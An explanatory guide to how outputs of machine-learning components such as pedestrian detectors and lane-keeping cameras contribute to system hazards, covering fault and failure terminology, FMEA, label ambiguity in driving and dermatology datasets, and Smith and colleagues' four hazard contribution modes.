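# How machine-learning component outputs contribute to system hazards: a guide to the classifications

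## Outputs, errors, failures and hazards

A machine-learning component of a system gets its function from training on data, not from rules written by a programmer. Engineers build such components into cars, surgical robots, unmanned aircraft and much ordinary software. Whether a wrong output endangers anyone depends on how the rest of the system uses it, and a system can also cause harm when every output of the component is right. Safety engineers have developed several classifications of these cases to tell whether a remedy belongs in the component or elsewhere in the system. The classifications take their terms partly from dependability engineering, the older study of how computer systems fail, and partly from machine learning. The two fields use several of the same words to mean different things.

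### A pedestrian detector and the car around it

An imaginary car has a camera behind its windscreen that sends an image, or frame, to a pedestrian detector twenty times a second. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 70 centimetres between frames. The detector is a neural network that engineers trained on street scenes with the people marked in them. For each frame, it outputs a list of boxes, one per person, each with an estimated position on the road. A tracker links each person's boxes from successive frames into a path and works out that person's walking speed and direction. A fusion stage combines these paths with radar measurements. The planner uses the result to choose a speed and a course, and operates the brakes accordingly.

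In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, such as hardware, software, people and the physical world. A component is itself a system with its own components, down to the level where the inner structure no longer interests the analyst. The detector is therefore a component of the driving software, which is a component of the car. The choice of level matters for safety because a detector on a laboratory bench can miss every pedestrian in the test set without hurting anyone. In *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, Pumfrey (1999) argues that safety belongs to a complete system in a given context, and that information about a component's failures becomes safety analysis only when someone relates those failures to hazards of the whole system.

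An output error is the difference between one of the component's outputs and its reference value, or ground truth, which is usually a human label or a measurement. Suppose the detector must report every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each to within one metre. A box 30 centimetres from the person's true position has an output error but still meets the requirement. A box two metres off, or a missing box, is a component failure, meaning an output error larger than the requirement allows.

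A hazard is a state or behaviour of the whole system, in this case the car, that can lead to harm under some conditions. In road safety, harm is mainly injury to people. The car is in a hazardous state when it approaches a person in its lane with no plan to slow down, even though the person may avoid harm by jumping back. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes using a classifier's error probability to calculate the probability of a hazard, which must then stay below a tolerable rate. The analyst can do this calculation only after identifying and classifying the ways in which the component's errors cause the hazard.

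ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines hazard more narrowly, restricting it to harm from malfunctioning behaviour. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, recommended widening the definition. They describe a driver who stops watching the road because the automated steering seems more capable than it is, which is dangerous even though nothing in the car has malfunctioned. A later standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise without any fault, and its central term for their source is "functional insufficiency".

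### Faults, errors and failures

Avižienis and colleagues arrange three terms in causal order. A fault is the presumed cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which the system's service departs from correct service. A fault can lie dormant for years until a particular input activates it.

Suppose a detector's training set included hardly any pedestrians under umbrellas. The detector then has a dormant fault from the day it is deployed. When a woman with an umbrella steps off the kerb, her image activates the fault, and wrong values spread through the network's layers. These values are the error. The detector fails only when it outputs a list of boxes without her. The missing box is an external fault for the tracker and may cause an error in the tracker's own state, which can lead to a failure there too. If this sequence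 reaches the planner, and the planner keeps the car at the same speed, the car as a whole has failed.

The sequence often stops early because many errors never reach the outside of the system. Avižienis and colleagues name two factors that determine whether an error does. The first is the system's structure, especially its redundancy. Designers add some redundancy on purpose, but some is accidental, since it is hard to build a system with none. The second is the system's behaviour, since the service may never need the part of the state that is wrong, or new data may overwrite that part before it is needed. If the woman is on the far pavement and walking away, the planner does not need her box. If she reappears in the next frame, the tracker can fill the gap.

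In this scheme, "error" means a deviation from a required state. In machine learning, it means the distance from the label in supervised learning, or from the best available action in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by collecting rewards. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) point out in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* that the reference for this distance need not be a requirement. A machine-learning engineer would therefore call the box that sits 30 centimetres off an error, but a dependability engineer would not. Once the distance exceeds what the requirement allows, it is an error in both senses.

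The meaning of "failure" also varies between papers. Kaindl and Kramer use it only for the complete loss of a component's ability to perform its function, and call a wrong answer an error. They would therefore class a missed pedestrian as an error, whereas Smith and colleagues would class it as a failure if the requirement rules it out. Error rates and failure rates from different papers therefore cannot be compared without first checking the definitions.

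### Failure modes and guide words

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a widely used way to connect the failures of parts with their consequences. The analyst lists the components and the ways in which each could fail (its failure modes), then traces the effect of each mode upward to the end effect on the system. BSI's *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006) explains that an effect at one level may be a cause of failure at the next. According to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, each mode is then rated for severity, frequency of occurrence and the chance of detecting the failure before it reaches the user. NASA describes a version that analyses software components instead of hardware ones. A row for the pedestrian detector might have "no box for a person within 50 metres" as its failure mode, "gap in the person's path" as the effect on the tracker, and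 "car does not brake" as the end effect.

The method is systematic and, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA*, identifies hazards that have an electrical or mechanical basis, and equipment whose single failure would be critical. But it always starts from a failure. Smith and colleagues observe that some failure modes don't contribute to any hazard, and that some outputs contribute to a hazard without having failed. They therefore propose their own categories, called hazard contribution modes, for use alongside FMEA.

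Filling in the failure-mode column is harder for software than for a valve. Software does not wear out; as Pumfrey notes, it can only contain flaws of specification or implementation, apart from trouble in the hardware that runs it. Analysts therefore work from guide words, short prompts about the ways in which an output could deviate. Five are common:

- Omission: the detector reports no box for a person who is there.
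- Commission: it reports a box where there is nobody.
- Early: a box reaches the fusion stage before the matching radar measurement, and the software pairs it with the previous one.
- Late: a box arrives 200 milliseconds after its frame, by which time a car at 50 km/h has moved nearly three metres.
- Value: the box is there and on time, but in the wrong place.

Avižienis and colleagues similarly divide failures into content failures and timing failures. They also classify failures by whether the system signals them to whoever depends on it. A detector normally doesn't signal that it has missed a pedestrian, because an empty list of boxes looks the same whether the street is empty or the detector has overlooked someone.

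Guide words have had mixed results in practice. When Pumfrey developed SHARD, a method for finding hazards in software designs, he began with a large set of tightly defined words. Analysts in the early case studies kept finding important deviations that fitted none of them, so he went back to a smaller, more general set. He also warns that a team that has worked through all the words may believe it has thought of everything.

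Learned functions present a more basic obstacle, because an analyst can apply a guide word only by knowing what the output should have been. ISO 26262 makes the same assumption. Salay and colleagues explain that it expects developers to specify a component's behaviour fully and verify each refinement against the specification. In machine learning, a training set replaces that specification, and it is necessarily incomplete. "Identify pedestrians" is a good high-level requirement that an engineer can trace to a hazard, but nobody has a detailed version. It is therefore unclear whether missing a man on a mobility scooter is an omission, or whether drawing a box around a life-size figure on a poster is a commission. The people who label training images can disagree about such cases. Salay and colleagues suggest partial specifications where possible, such as requiring that a pedestrian be less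 than nine feet tall. This rule removes some false boxes but does not help the detector find people it misses.

Salay and colleagues are less worried about the failure modes. They argue that a fault in a machine-learning component can only raise the rate of incorrect outputs, and that the existing failure analysis applies because most software failures are already incorrect outputs. This is right about the form of the failure, but it leaves out most of what a safety engineer needs to know. The term "omission" covers the woman under the umbrella along with everyone else the detector might overlook, but it does not specify the light, the distance or the number of frames, which determine whether the car brakes in time.

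The same authors say that engineers must assume that a machine-learning component will fail periodically. If the detector in the example misses a pedestrian in one of every thousand frames, it will miss a pedestrian who stays in view once every 50 seconds on average. FMEA is most useful when failures are rare enough to study one by one. These misses are routine, so the safety question is mostly what happens after a miss.

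### Reliability and safety

Components that fail routinely can be made more reliable, but Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that a system of reliable parts is not necessarily safe. By her definitions, neither reliability nor safety implies the other. Reliability is the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

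Leveson's main example of reliable parts in an unsafe system is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When its landing legs deployed during descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software interpreted the signals as a touchdown, in line with what its engineers knew about such signals, and shut down the descent engines too soon. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software both met their requirements. Leveson classes the loss as a component interaction accident, as opposed to one that begins with the failure of a part.

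Avižienis and colleagues would describe the software differently, because they judge failure against the system's intended function rather than its written specification. A component can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, in which case the fault lies in the specification. They accept that failures judged this way "can be subjective and disputable". For Leveson, a component that meets its specified requirements has not failed, however bad the result. Both accounts give the same cause for the crash, but they differ on whether a list of component failures should have included it. It would not be included under Leveson's stricter usage, which is also the usual one in writing on machine-learning components.

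Leveson adds that where there are no requirements, specified or assumed, there can be no failure, because any behaviour is acceptable. The vaguer the pedestrian detector's requirement, the less clear it is what counts as a failure of that component. The hazard is still definite, because it depends on whether the car is heading for somebody.

A system can also be safe when some of its parts are unreliable. Fail-safe designs rely on this, and Leveson notes that human operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that were wrong for the circumstances, although others have caused accidents by following their procedures. In the example, a detector that mistakes dustbins for people makes a car stop needlessly. This poses little danger at walking pace in a car park, but can cause a rear-end collision in the fast lane of a motorway. Engineers can set the detector to report people on weaker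 evidence, so that it misses fewer people and gives more false detections, but no setting is safe everywhere.

Correctness and safety therefore need to be judged separately. An output is correct if it matches the ground truth for the frame, but whether it is safe depends on the car, the road and the people on it. The table below gives an example of each combination of correct or wrong output and safe or unsafe result. "Safe" describes only the situation in that example, where a wrong output may have ended safely because a designer provided for it or because of redundancy that nobody planned.

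| | System safe | System hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Output correct** | A woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. The detector boxes her in every frame, the planner slows the car, and she crosses. | On a motorway the detector correctly boxes a road worker behind a concrete barrier. The planner treats any person near the lane as about to enter it and brakes hard in front of a lorry. |
| **Output wrong** | The detector misses the woman in a single frame. The tracker continues her path from the earlier frames, and the car goes on slowing. | The detector misses her in 30 successive frames, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres. The tracker drops her path, the radar return is too weak to replace it, and the car keeps its speed. |

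## What counts as a correct output

All the classifications start from whether the component's output was correct, which depends on what the engineer compares it with. Engineers use four references: a human label, a physical measurement, the optimum of a loss or reward function, and a written requirement. When these disagree, one analyst may record a component failure where another records a correct output, and they will look for the fix in different parts of the system.

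### One output and four references

Suppose the pedestrian detector must also distinguish pedestrians from riders. A man waits at a red light astride his bicycle, with one foot on the road. The detector reports a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0.7.

The annotator who labelled this frame could not see the man's foot and marked him as a rider, so the detector's output is wrong by the human label. A laser scanner measures his distance as 20.4 metres, so the reported position is accurate enough, but this measurement does not show whether he is a pedestrian or a rider. The written requirement defines anyone with a foot on the ground as a pedestrian, so by that rule the detector is right and the annotator is wrong.

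Training minimizes a quantity called the loss function. A common choice for classifiers is cross-entropy. If p is the confidence in "pedestrian", the loss is −ln p for an image labeled "pedestrian" and −ln(1 − p) for one labeled "rider". Suppose the training set had a hundred images much like this one, and annotators called 70 of the men pedestrians and 30 riders. The average loss is then −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. That confidence is optimal, yet the answer "pedestrian" would disagree with the label on about three in ten similar test images.

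In reinforcement learning there may be no label, and an output is judged against the action that earns the most reward. Smith and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft that has learned to avoid collisions by banking left. When another aircraft suddenly appears head-on at short range, the rules of the air require both to bank right. Banking left is then the best action according to the reward function, but it breaks the rules and may be fatal if the other pilot follows them.

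The positions in driving datasets are also partly human work, because annotators fit three-dimensional boxes to the points from a laser scanner. A rotating scanner typically takes 100 milliseconds per turn. A car at 30 metres per second travels three metres in that time, but all the boxes for the turn carry the same timestamp. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) suspect that annotators fitted boxes to whichever points they had, regardless of when the scanner recorded them. After correcting for each object's motion in two public datasets and one of their own, they found original boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place. The errors affected benchmark scores by more than a new method usually gains over the previous best. The corrected positions are also estimates, since they rely on a model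 of how vehicles move. The problem is small for pedestrians, since someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers only 15 centimetres in one turn of the scanner.

### Hard cases in a street scene

A life-size figure on a bus-shelter poster looks like a person in a camera image, and an annotator may or may not box it, depending on the instructions. A laser scanner registers a flat panel. If the requirement is to report people on or near the road, a box around the figure is a false detection, even though the detector has recognised the picture correctly. A reflection is different because the person exists. When a shop window reflects a woman on the opposite pavement, the detector correctly reports a woman but will place her inside the shop.

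People with bicycles are hard to label because they can fall between two classes, pedestrian and cyclist. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes the one-foot-on-the-ground rule as widely used. Under this rule, someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, but in many images the annotator cannot see the person's feet or tell whether the person is on the bicycle or beside it. The instructions could add a default for hidden legs, but the paper argues that no finite set of rules covers every case and that a long guide causes further errors because annotators forget parts of it. The problem also occurs on the road. Before the 2018 crash in Tempe, the software of an Uber test car kept changing its label for a woman pushing a bicycle.

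When people are hidden, the reference depends on which sensor the component uses. *AutoVDC* (2025) reports that KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, includes boxes around objects that are almost completely hidden from the camera, though they may be present in the three-dimensional data. It counts these boxes as errors for a camera-based detector. That is a fair way to judge the detector, but the car must still account for a child behind a van. That requirement has to go to another sensor or to the planner, which can slow the car where the view is blocked.

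Annotators may agree that a half-hidden person is there but disagree about where to draw the box. Suppose a woman 1.75 metres tall stands behind a parked car that hides everything below 90 centimetres. One annotator boxes the visible part and another the whole body. The overlap of the two boxes, their shared area divided by their combined area, is 0.49. A common threshold for counting a match is 0.5, so a detector that follows one convention would be scored as having missed the person and made a false detection if the labels follow the other.

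The choice also affects her estimated position. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and the software calculates distance from where the bottom of the box appears to meet the road, a box around the visible part puts her 50 metres away. The detector has drawn that box perfectly, but the car has 30 metres less to stop in than the planner calculates. Annotating the whole body avoids this error but requires guessing where the hidden part is. According to Justo Miro and colleagues, annotators typically enter a standard size when part of an object is out of view.

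### Missing and disputed labels in driving data

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured how many objects the original labels in common datasets miss. They re-annotated four image datasets, including the street scenes of KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators drew a box around every object they could find, and at least 11 people then classified each box. Experts counted the visible objects that each set of labels had missed in samples of the images. The original labels had missed 41.5% in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, compared with 11.6% and 3.8% for the new ones.

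The KITTI figure overstates the problem because it includes objects in regions that the original annotators had marked "don't care". A stricter count included only objects at least 40 pixels high whose new labels had a probability of at least 0.8. In that count, missing boxes equalled 2.4% of the original number of labels, misplaced boxes 5.5% and wrong classes 1.2%. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate. Its semi-automatic method for finding such errors overlooked up to 66% of them, and careless relabelling could add more errors than it removed.

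The new labels changed the scores of existing detectors. On KITTI, the detector RT-DETR-L fell from 78.5 to 27.3 in average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false detections. Grounding DINO, which can look for objects named in text and was not trained specifically on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues call the model rankings largely stable, which fits the two datasets of everyday scenes but not KITTI, where Grounding DINO went from fourth of six to first. Detectors trained on KITTI had probably learned to leave out the objects its original labels leave out, so much of their apparent decline comes from the change in labeling convention.

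Annotators can disagree because the image is unclear or because one of them makes a mistake. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives an example in which five people labelled two figures in a street scene. Four marked one figure "pedestrian" and the other "bicycle", while the fifth did the reverse, apparently by mixing the two up. The paper also describes "soft" disagreements, in which some annotators decline to answer because, for instance, a face is not visible. A four-to-one vote can result from either cause, but checking the image again would recover a right answer only if the cause was a mistake.

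### Disagreeing dermatologists

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) evaluated skin-condition classifiers in a way that accounts for disagreement among dermatologists. Each case in their dataset has three photographs of a skin problem, and several dermatologists ranked the conditions they suspected, out of 419 possibilities. The usual method gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and so on, then treats the condition with the most points as the ground truth. Stutz and colleagues instead used statistical models of the rankings to draw 1,000 plausible sets of probabilities for the conditions in each case, and scored four classifiers against all of them.

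In one case assessed by six dermatologists, the two likeliest conditions were haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Which of the two ranked first varied from draw to draw. One classifier's three suggestions left out melanoma and included the likeliest condition in only 70% of the draws under one of the models. Another classifier suggested both conditions, so its suggestions included the likeliest one in every draw. If the official label were haemangioma, ordinary scoring would mark both classifiers correct.

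The top diagnosis was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. The share of cases in which a classifier's three suggestions included the most likely condition varied by up to 4% between the best and worst draws. Stutz and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the two or three suggestions had to match the two or three most likely conditions. Accuracy fell sharply, and the ranking of the four classifiers changed. The stricter test measures something different, so uncertainty alone does not explain the new ranking, but the choice of reference can still determine which model a developer selects. In an informal review of the most disputed cases, two dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to annotators' mistakes.

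*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* reports similar difficulty with magnified images of skin that neural networks consistently misclassified. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, dermatologists' agreement with the official labels was 0.61 for ordinary images and 0.08 for these. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another (0.275 compared with 0.456), which suggests that the images were ambiguous and not just mislabelled. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that when the reference answers are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. A low score on such images is therefore weak evidence that a component is poor.

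### Label distributions and partial specifications

One remedy is to store the distribution of annotators' answers as the label. If seven out of ten annotators call a figure a pedestrian, that class gets 0.7. The distribution depends on how the annotators worked and how far the evaluator trusts them. In Stutz and colleagues' method, if the evaluator trusts the dermatologists completely, the top-ranked diagnosis is fixed, even if several diagnoses remain plausible. Penquitt and colleagues found that showing annotators a suggested class raised that class's share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, but not for KITTI's road users. Their distributions also cover only an object's class, not the position of its box, so they would not help with the woman behind the parked car.

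Some developers may prefer to drop ambiguous cases. Schwirten and colleagues score the ambiguity of a figure as 1 − (1 − u) × |2y − 1|, where u is the share of annotators who cannot tell whether it is a person and y is the share of "yes" among the others. If six out of ten answer "yes", two answer "no" and two cannot tell, the score is 0.6. They used a model to estimate the annotators' answers for a European street dataset, then trained one detector on all the data and another without the figures that scored 0.65 or more. The second detector made fewer false detections but missed slightly more people. It also did worse on heavily hidden people, because the figures left out of its training were disproportionately hidden. This is a poor trade-off for a car, because people who step out from between parked vehicles are partly hidden at first.

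A partial specification approaches the problem from the requirement. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, builds one from assumptions and guarantees. For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A, the output M(i) must satisfy the guarantees G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

To make "detect a pedestrian in the road" usable, engineers would have to state which characteristics make something a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden a pedestrian can be and still have to be detected, and how many wrong frames in a row the system can tolerate. For example, they might assume that at least half of the body is visible, and guarantee that the detector never misses the same person in more than five successive frames, which is about 3.5 metres of travel at 50 km/h. Small deviations from the ground truth then no longer matter. ISO 21448 calls a gap in these statements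 an insufficiency of specification.

Nobody can check every input, so Burton requires only a minimum probability of correct output and estimates that probability from tests. The tests still need labels showing where the pedestrians are. If 2% of the pedestrians in a test set are unlabelled, the test cannot confirm that a detector misses fewer than one in a thousand, because it does not count misses among that 2%.

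### Requirements tied to human perception

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) require that a change to an image not affect the component's answers if it does not affect people's answers. They score the visible change from 0, for a change that people cannot see or that improves the image, towards 1 as the image degrades. About 2,000 people took part in experiments in which they saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and said whether it showed a car. Some photographs were unaltered, and others had one of eight alterations, such as frost, blur or noise. With frost, people's accuracy held up to a change of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent with those for the clean photographs up to 0.91.

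Two kinds of requirement use these limits. Correctness-preservation requires the component to be as accurate on the altered images as on the originals, which engineers can check only with labels. Prediction-preservation requires the component's answers to stay the same after the alteration, which engineers can check on unlabelled images.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Failing did not always mean a large loss of accuracy. ResNet50's accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points under noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. With that much uncertainty, even a network whose measured accuracy did not fall at all would have failed. The evidence was clearer for one classifier, which lost eight percentage points on small, low-resolution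 images when the contrast changed. The paper also reports a wider gap between people and networks than earlier tests had found, especially for blur.

The method covers only part of correctness. A detector that misses a woman under an umbrella in both clear weather and light fog satisfies prediction-preservation, because its answer has not changed. The experiments covered only whether an image contained a car, and Hu and colleagues leave other vision tasks to future work. Their limits apply only to images of the same kind as those in the experiment. Human eyesight is also not always the right standard for a car, which may have radar and can be expected to notice things its driver would miss in the dark.

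### Setting limits on consequences instead of labels

The car must not hit the man at the red light, whether he is a pedestrian or a rider. If the planner treats both classes alike, a safety requirement could limit the consequences of an output without requiring a true label. But planners also predict movement, and a wrong class can lead to a collision if the planner uses it to predict where the man will be. A pedestrian at 1.5 metres per second covers three metres in two seconds, while a rider at five metres per second covers ten.

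Grouping labels by their consequences removes only the disagreements within each group, as the dermatology data show. Users need roughly the same advice for all conditions of similar risk, so Stutz and colleagues replaced the 419 conditions with low, medium and high risk. Average certainty rose, but the risk level remained very uncertain for many cases because some dermatologists suspected something harmless and others something dangerous.

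A limit on consequences also needs its own reference. Braking on a motorway is needlessly dangerous if the figure is on a poster but essential if it is a real person, so whoever judges the result must know whether anyone was there. A physical measurement can often establish this better than an annotator can, and then there is no need to agree on what to call the figure. The objection is therefore right about the car, whose hazards do not depend on anyone's labels. But the detector's developers still need limits they can test on individual outputs, so Smith and colleagues set bounds on accuracy separately from the safety threshold.

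## The four hazard contribution modes

An accurate output can still be unsafe, because accuracy and safety have separate limits. At a New York workshop in February 2020, Smith and colleagues presented a scheme for classifying the component outputs that can bring the whole system into a hazardous state. It sorts them by whether they are accurate and whether the developers expected performance of that kind, which gives four hazard contribution modes: expected and accurate, expected with error, unexpected and accurate, and unexpected with error.

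Smith and colleagues hypothesise that the modes apply to every kind of machine learning and to purely digital systems such as enterprise software. Their examples all come from cars and aircraft, and none involves unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for structure in unlabelled data.

### Five errors in one measurement

An imaginary car has a lane-keeping system with a camera component that estimates the distance from the left wheels to the left edge of the lane. The output error is positive when the estimate is too large, so the car is closer to the edge than the steering controller assumes. The engineers call an estimate accurate if it is within 5 cm of the true distance, but the written requirement allows an error of up to 20 cm in either direction.

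The safety threshold depends on the rest of the car. The controller's target distance between the wheels and the edge is 40 cm, but gusts of wind and slow steering can bring the wheels up to 37 cm closer. That leaves 3 cm for error in the component's estimate. If the estimate is more than 3 cm too large, a strong enough gust can put the wheels over the line.

| Output error | Accuracy band (±5 cm) | Requirement (±20 cm) | Safety threshold (+3 cm) | Mode, if the performance is expected |
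|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 cm | Not accurate | Met | Safe | None |
| +1 cm | Accurate | Met | Safe | None |
| +4 cm | Accurate | Met | Unsafe | Expected and accurate |
| +10 cm | Not accurate | Met | Unsafe | Expected with error |
| +25 cm | Not accurate | Failed | Unsafe | Expected with error |

Smith and colleagues draw the same five cases as a diagram without numbers. They call an output like the one with the +10 cm error "operationally acceptable" because it is imprecise but meets the requirement. They assume that engineers can set a safety threshold for the whole system and give the component a share of it, but they don't cover how to do this. In the example, the share depends on the steering as much as on the camera. A controller that let the car stray by only 20 cm would raise the component's threshold to +20 cm. The errors of +4 and +10 cm would then be safe, even though the component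 had not changed.

The diagram is deliberately simplified. An error of −10 cm is safe for the left edge, but it moves the car 10 cm towards the right edge, which needs its own threshold. Smith and colleagues note that real limits may be regions or more complicated shapes, especially for classifiers. If a detector mistakes a rider for a pedestrian, the error can't be measured in centimetres and compared with a limit.

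"Accurate" also has a narrower meaning here than in most writing on machine learning. It describes a single output, which is either accurate or not, whereas a classifier's accuracy is usually the share of test images it gets right.

### Comparison with failure modes

An analyst who applied FMEA to the camera component would list errors of +25 cm and −25 cm because both break the requirement, even though the −25 cm error only makes the car keep further from the left edge. The analyst would not list +4 cm or +10 cm, because the component has not failed in either case. The hazard contribution modes cover all three hazardous errors (+4, +10 and +25 cm) and, for the left edge, leave out −25 cm. Smith and colleagues also describe their modes as more abstract than failure modes.

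The mistake here is arguably in the requirement. A requirement derived from the safety threshold would allow an error of no more than +3 cm, and FMEA would then find all three hazardous errors. Where an error has a size, the modes are therefore mainly useful for showing that a requirement is too loose. A tighter limit does not help when the component measures the wrong object with perfect accuracy, as in one of Smith and colleagues' examples.

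Other engineers have kept FMEA but applied it to the development process. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) goes through each stage of a typical machine-learning pipeline and lists possible failures and remedies. An unbalanced training set can be a failure mode in such an analysis, whereas in Smith and colleagues' scheme it is a cause, and the analyst still has to work out which hazardous output it produces.

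### Expected and unexpected performance

Performance is expected when the component does at least as well in operation as it did in validation, the testing before release, on inputs that the system requirements cover. Expected performance includes the errors that validation revealed. Unexpected performance is output that nobody anticipated and that validation did not reveal. It includes effects that emerge only in the whole system, for example when two features interact in an unforeseen way.

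Smith and colleagues also equate expected performance with required performance, but in their own diagram an expected output can fail its requirement, as with the +25 cm error. Describing expected performance as what validation showed fits the four modes better.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the expected and accurate mode with a lane-keeping component on a road with temporary or removed markings. The component finds an old marking, locates it correctly and gives an accurate distance to it, and the car drifts into the next lane. They remark that such roads confuse even experienced drivers. In their account, this mode arises when the safety analysis has identified a condition that can lead to a hazard, such as a sensor malfunction or unusual surroundings, but the developers have not represented it properly in the training data, the tests or the function that training optimizes. The developers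 have then defined the set of safe states too broadly, so it includes some unsafe ones.

The expected with error mode can occur on an ordinary road with clear markings. Inaccuracies in the sensor readings, the position of the sensor, the processing of the image and the fusion of measurements all affect the estimate. If a misaligned camera adds 4 cm, image processing 3 cm and the network another 3 cm, the total is the +10 cm error in the table. The component places the lane edge too far away, and a steering correction that should keep the car in its lane takes it out. Deliberate tampering with the input can have the same effect. Smith and colleagues give three causes:

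- The training data are unbalanced and do not show how inputs and outputs relate to the safety threshold.
- The function that training optimizes takes too little account of the threshold.
- Validation does not cover the operating conditions that affect the threshold.

An example of the unexpected and accurate mode is an unmanned aircraft that banks left in a head-on encounter, against the rules of the air. Such an encounter could occur in uncontrolled airspace, which the aircraft shares with human pilots. The training data may have included too few sudden head-on encounters, or the tests may have left out some combinations of approach angle, speed and aircraft type. The mode can also arise where there is no ground truth.

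In the example of the "unexpected with error" mode, a pedestrian in dark clothing stands against a dark background in poor visibility. The detector did well on average in validation, but it misses the pedestrian and the car does not brake. Smith and colleagues treat this as a special form of covariate shift, in which the inputs in operation are distributed differently from those in training. They also describe prior shift, a change in the distribution of outputs, and concept shift, a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. They propose dataset shift, the general term for all three, and insufficient validation as the particular causes of unexpected performance. They expect the other causes to overlap with those of the expected modes.

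### Prevention and runtime detection

Developers can prepare a component for conditions they know about. For accurate but hazardous outputs, Smith and colleagues recommend including the known precursors of a hazard in the training and validation data, penalizing them in the loss function, and testing how the component handles them. For outputs with error, they recommend deriving a valid safety threshold for the component and using it in the data, the loss function, and the tests.

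In the lane example, an ordinary squared loss treats errors of +10 cm and −10 cm alike, although only the first is unsafe. If e is the error in centimetres, a loss that takes account of the threshold could be

L(e) = e² + 10 × max(0, e − 3)²

An error of −10 cm then gives a loss of 100 and an error of +10 cm gives a loss of 590, so training pushes the network towards placing the edge too close. If the annotators had measured the distance to old markings, the extra term would not help, because the component would reproduce those labels exactly and have a loss of zero.

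Developers cannot write a penalty for a condition they have not thought of, so Smith and colleagues think the unexpected modes will depend more on measures that work while the system is running. A monitor can check outputs against safety bounds. The system can disengage a hazardous output, or the whole component, when confidence in it is too low. Engineers can also build the same function in two different ways and watch for disagreement. A fuller description of the operating environment, better data and more thorough validation can still help prevent unexpected performance. Some preventive measures have drawbacks. More diverse training data may keep the learning algorithm from converging on a solution, and formal analysis of robustness may be of little use for very improbable risks.

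The scheme relies on *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) for its confidence measure. A follow-up, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), reports a trial on an aviation platform with a deep neural network. As it ran, the system computed a level of confidence that specified properties held. Engineers had to judge what to do when confidence fell, because each intervention that reduced the safety risk could also reduce performance. The trial supports the feasibility of such measures, but engineers still have to choose the cut-off.

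### The published argument pattern

A safety case sets out why a system is acceptably safe and links each claim to evidence. Smith and colleagues wrote a reusable template for this argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects claims to the arguments, assumptions and evidence behind them. They published it only for the expected and accurate mode. An engineer fills in the component's name and the hazard, and repeats the argument for every hazard the component could contribute to.

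The top-level claim is that this mode is acceptably managed for the component. Two lines of argument support it. In the first, the engineer must show, for each of the component's outputs, either that the output is not hazardous when accurate or that the system masks (suppresses) its value once it exceeds the safety threshold. The masking option rests on the explicit assumption that the system can detect when an output has crossed the threshold. The other line of argument is that the developers have dealt with each cause of the mode, for example by including known hazard precursors in the training data.

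For the lane-keeping component, the engineer cannot claim that an error of +4 cm is harmless, so they must argue that the system will suppress the output. This is difficult because, when the true distance is 40 cm, a monitor cannot detect the error from the 44 cm estimate alone. A second sensor with an uncertainty of 10 cm would not reveal it either. With the old lane marking, a second camera might measure the same marking and agree with the first.

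*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines how hard such monitors are to specify. A monitor that checks only outputs does not need to reproduce the component's reasoning, but its designers must define a safe output without knowing the input behind it. Many monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs are themselves built with machine learning. Other inputs look familiar but still cause the component to fail, and engineers can hardly specify these because they do not anticipate them.

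When the monitor and backup must meet aviation's highest assurance level, current processes require the monitor to correctly detect every failure condition of the machine-learning function under all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues find it unclear whether this is feasible. A hazardous output that is accurate may be even harder to detect, because the component has not failed. The assumption about detection therefore needs at least as much evidence as the claims around it, but the template gives no method for obtaining that evidence.

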